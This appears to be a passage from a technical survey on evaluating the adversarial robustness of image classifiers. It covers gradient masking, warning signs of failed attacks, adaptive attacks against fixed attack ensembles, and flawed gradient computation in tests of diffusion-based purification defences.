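The largest drop, for JEM-10, came from reusing adversarial images made for JEM-0, not from gradient averaging. JEM can refine an image with random steps before classifying it; JEM-0 takes none and JEM-10 takes ten. Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 without averaging, because randomness has little influence on it, and then tested the same images on JEM-10. In the published scores, the ten steps added 27.8 points of robustness. On the reused images, they add 3.6 points, and an attack designed for JEM-10 might reduce that further.

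FAB's adversarial images lie too close to the decision boundary to work well against randomised models. JEM-10, one such model, kept 63.07% accuracy under FAB, over 50 points more than under APGD with cross-entropy.

For the two stochastic defences in their study, Athalye and colleagues ruled out errors caused by chance by counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still 0% with random resizing and padding, and less than 10% with random dropping of neurons.

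### Warning signs

A few simple tests can reveal a failed attack. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the gradients are useful.

**Accuracy stays above 0% with an unlimited perturbation.** At ε = 255/255, the attacker can submit any image. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.5 is already enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. A deterministic model gives that image one label, so its true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, can't exceed 10%.

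**A larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful.** A larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can never rise with ε, and it should fall clearly when ε grows a lot.

An iterative attack has many chances to correct its direction, so it should do at least as well as a one-step attack. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss.

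**A gradient-free attack beats the white-box attacks.** If the extra information in the gradients makes an attack worse, the gradients are probably misleading.

**Random sampling succeeds where the gradient attacks fail.** Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling at least 100,000 random points in the ball. Random points raise the loss very little compared with following a useful gradient, so they should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed.

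The first two signs follow from the definition of robust accuracy, so they prove that the attack has missed adversarial examples. Differences between attacks are weaker evidence, because they can also come from different budgets or settings. Even a robust network can show such a warning sign. On the MNIST network with a provable robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 93.97%, while the best gradient attack lowered it only to 94.88%.

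An evaluation can also be wrong without showing any warning signs. Square Attack left JEM-10 with 79.32% accuracy, well above the published 47.6%. An evaluator comparing the two would have seen nothing suspicious, even though the published figure was almost 38 points too high.

### A worked diagnosis: ballot marks

*Busting the Paper Ballot* shows several of these signs in undefended networks that classify small images from ballot papers as filled-in or empty bubbles. The table gives the accuracy under attack of one of these networks, a ResNet-20, on 500 filled-in and 500 empty bubbles that it had classified correctly before the attack. Its training data included many ambiguous marks.

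| Attack | ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 72.1% | 75.1% | 66.8% | 64.2% | 48.0% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| MIM, cross-entropy | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| APGD, margin loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 4/255, accuracies under PGD, MIM and APGD with cross-entropy agree to within 0.2 points, but the true accuracy is 0%, so the agreement does not confirm the estimate. The problem is visible at larger ε, where accuracy under MIM is still 16.6% even when the attack may change every pixel completely, and accuracy under APGD rises from 16.8% to 64.4% although the attacker has more freedom.

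In a separate test in the same study, the gradient was exactly zero on the first step of PGD for 179 of 1,000 bubbles (17.9%). This is close to the 16.6% that survived PGD and MIM, although the tests used different random samples. The two attacks probably failed on the images where a zero gradient kept them from taking a first step, which would also explain why ε made no difference. In one example that the study traces by hand, the correct class's logit was about 98 higher than the other class's, whose probability rounded to zero.

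A second ResNet-20, trained only on clear marks, had zero gradients for all 1,000 bubbles. PGD, MIM and APGD with cross-entropy left its accuracy at 100% at every ε. The margin loss reduced it to 50% at 64/255 and to 0% at 255/255.

FGSM did almost exactly as well as the margin loss on this second network, so a one-step attack clearly beat the iterative ones. This is hard to reconcile with the zero gradients, which give FGSM no direction either. The study doesn't explain the result. Perhaps the FGSM code computed the loss in a way that avoided the rounding.

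A warning sign can prove that an attack is broken without proving that the accuracy measured with it was too high. On the second network, the result at 255/255 proves that the cross-entropy attacks were broken. They never moved the image, so they gave 100% accuracy at 8/255 without testing anything. However, even the margin loss left accuracy at 100% at 8/255.

Attack failures can be found by examining the course of each attack as well as the network's final accuracy. Pintor and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), proposed automatic checks that detect missing gradients, predictions that change erratically near the image, attacks that stop while the loss is still rising, and attacks that find an adversarial example along the way but return a later image that the model classifies correctly. Each check comes with a suggested repair, such as more iterations or a smoother replacement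 for the missing gradient.

### Fixed ensembles and adaptive attacks

When the standard attacks fail, the evaluator needs an attack designed for the particular defence. Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if it is built after every detail of the defence is settled, with full knowledge of how the defence works. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data in machine learning, which developers shouldn't use to tune a model.

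The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues make adaptive attacks a central recommendation. They also advise evaluators to check that attacks converge, try gradient-free attacks and publish code. According to *Busting the Paper Ballot*, the guidelines also warn that running several iterative white-box attacks is not a useful form of analysis. PGD, MIM and APGD agreed on the ballot classifier, which shows why running several such attacks adds little.

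Yet developers' own adaptive attacks are often weak. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers knew that ordinary gradient steps would not work on this input, so they designed a special attack. Under that attack, the network kept 50% accuracy, or 80% if it had also trained against the attack. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training reached 47% without the encoding, so adding the encoding had made adversarial training less effective.

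In the developers' own tests, adversarial images generated using another network reduced the accuracy of the 80% model to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attack with no access to the model had worked better than their white-box attack.

The pattern continued after the guidelines appeared. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein also observed that researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could still evaluate their defences poorly. They blamed the lack of a method that works reliably without tuning for each defence, and offered AutoAttack as a remedy.

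Supporters of a fixed ensemble value it because its scores are comparable across defences, whereas the score from an adaptive attack depends on the skill and patience of the person who designs it. If one evaluator reduces a defence to 40% accuracy and another reduces a different defence to 30%, the first defence may be more robust, or the second evaluator may be better at designing attacks.

Those who favour adaptive attacks can reply that a fixed ensemble tests only for known weaknesses. An adaptive attack can use whatever is unusual about the defence. For example, the developers of random resizing and padding had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

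Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses of the result. An adaptive attack that succeeds proves the defence is vulnerable, whoever designed it, but a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, particularly if the defence's own developers designed it. A fixed ensemble is therefore better for ranking defences, while an adaptive attack by an outsider is better for testing a surprising claim.

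Outsiders have to get a defence running before they can test an attack on it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers on varied defences with public code, but could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' work on each. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions. Their benchmark then tests whether language models can write the attacks. Models from early 2025 could break most of a set of simplified defences written for teaching, but only a small minority of the real ones. Current models can probably do better. If models become good at this task, adaptive attacks will depend less on the few people skilled enough to design them.

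### Masking in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training held up well in Athalye and colleagues' study, but it can also produce masked gradients. The training loss falls whenever the attack used in training fails, which can happen because the network has become robust or because its gradients no longer lead to the adversarial examples.

TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, rewards similar outputs on clean and perturbed images. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some TRADES runs on multi-class tasks produce networks that look more robust than they are. The paper attributes this to gradient masking, based on the shape of the loss surface and how well attacks converge. In *AUTO-ART*, a literature review with a software toolkit, Talluri (2026) identifies the batch size, learning rate and weight of the TRADES penalty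 as settings that matter.

The masking sometimes disappears later in the same run, which the paper on TRADES calls "self-healing". The paper proposes imitating this effect by measuring masking during training and adding Gaussian noise to the images when necessary. Because of this instability, an evaluator can't assume that results for one TRADES network hold for another. She has to check each network's gradients, even if its training method has a good reputation.

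Talluri's toolkit automatically screens for masking before it runs the compute-intensive attacks. Talluri reports that the screening was right in 92% of the configurations it flagged. This figure covers only the flagged configurations, so an evaluator can't use it to work out how many masked networks passed the screening.

### Wrong gradients in tests of purification

Diffusion-based purification can combine all the difficulties that Athalye and colleagues described. The defence adds random noise to an image, then cleans the image before classification using a diffusion model, a generative network that removes noise in many small steps. The defence's gradients are random and have to pass through dozens of network evaluations. Storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory, so evaluators looked for shortcuts.

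According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most work on diffusion-based purification treated BPDA, which needs no gradient through the purifier, as the strongest adaptive white-box attack. But the usual version of BPDA assumes that the purifier returns nearly the same image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how different purifiers change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression largely preserve the image's structure, so the assumption works fairly well for them. Diffusion models change the structure much more, so the approximate gradient no longer matches what the purifier does.

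DiffPure is one of the best-known diffusion defences. Its developers ran AutoAttack with gradients computed through the whole process. They used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing every step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* questions this approach too, because the result depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

Evaluators can avoid both approximations with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest. This gives the exact gradient but takes more computation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined checkpointing with averaging over random draws and found that DiffPure and GDMP, another purifier, were less robust than their developers had claimed.

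*ADBM* (2024) used the same combination with PGD, with many iterations and many draws per step. In its tests of different samplers and numbers of denoising steps, DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 41.0% and 45.8%. According to Talluri, a 2025 paper by Kassis and colleagues reaches the stronger conclusion that the robustness of diffusion-based purification collapses under correct gradients and enough random draws, even if the defence takes a majority vote over several purified copies.

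These failures came from the software that computed the gradients as much as from the choice of attack. If the computed gradient is inaccurate, all of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks share the same error. To test for this, the evaluator can hold the random draws fixed, move a few images slightly along their computed gradients, and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

### High scores without adversarial training

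*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* recently reported a surprisingly high 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a defence that uses neither technique. The evaluation used the "rand" version of AutoAttack and averaged 20 gradients per step.

The network, called AKOrN, consists of units that behave like coupled oscillators and pull their neighbours towards a consistent state, so in principle a perturbation that disturbs only a few units should fade instead of growing. AKOrN reached 64.98% without special pretraining. Pretraining it to predict one altered view of an image from another added 11.65 points. The same pretraining gave an ordinary ResNet almost no robustness, so the oscillators seem to be responsible for most of the effect.

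The paper presents its result as an improvement on DiffPure, which it lists at 71.29% under the same version of AutoAttack. *ADBM* measured DiffPure at 41.0% to 45.8%, using exact gradients and more draws. Even if some settings differ, the gap shows that a defence can score above 70% in this kind of test and still be much less robust, so beating DiffPure's score is weak evidence of robustness.

The developers checked for masked gradients using Square Attack, PGD with up to 100 steps and five restarts, and adversarial images transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50. These checks are useful, but each has limits. Square Attack had been far too weak on JEM, the PGD attack averaged only five gradients per step, and adversarial images often transfer poorly between very different networks.

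When each oscillator rotated in four dimensions instead of two, robust accuracy fell sharply, while clean accuracy improved. The developers interpret this as a sign that robustness depends on particular dynamics. The result would also fit a network that masks its gradients with two dimensions but not with four.

All these figures, including the 64.98% for AKOrN alone, come from the developers' own evaluation. An outsider could test the claim the way Croce and Hein tested JEM. The defence's randomness comes from the oscillators' starting states, and the paper also describes a network with fixed starting states. The outsider could run all four standard AutoAttack attacks on the fixed network, including the targeted runs that AutoAttack's "rand" version leaves out, and then classify the resulting images with the randomised network.
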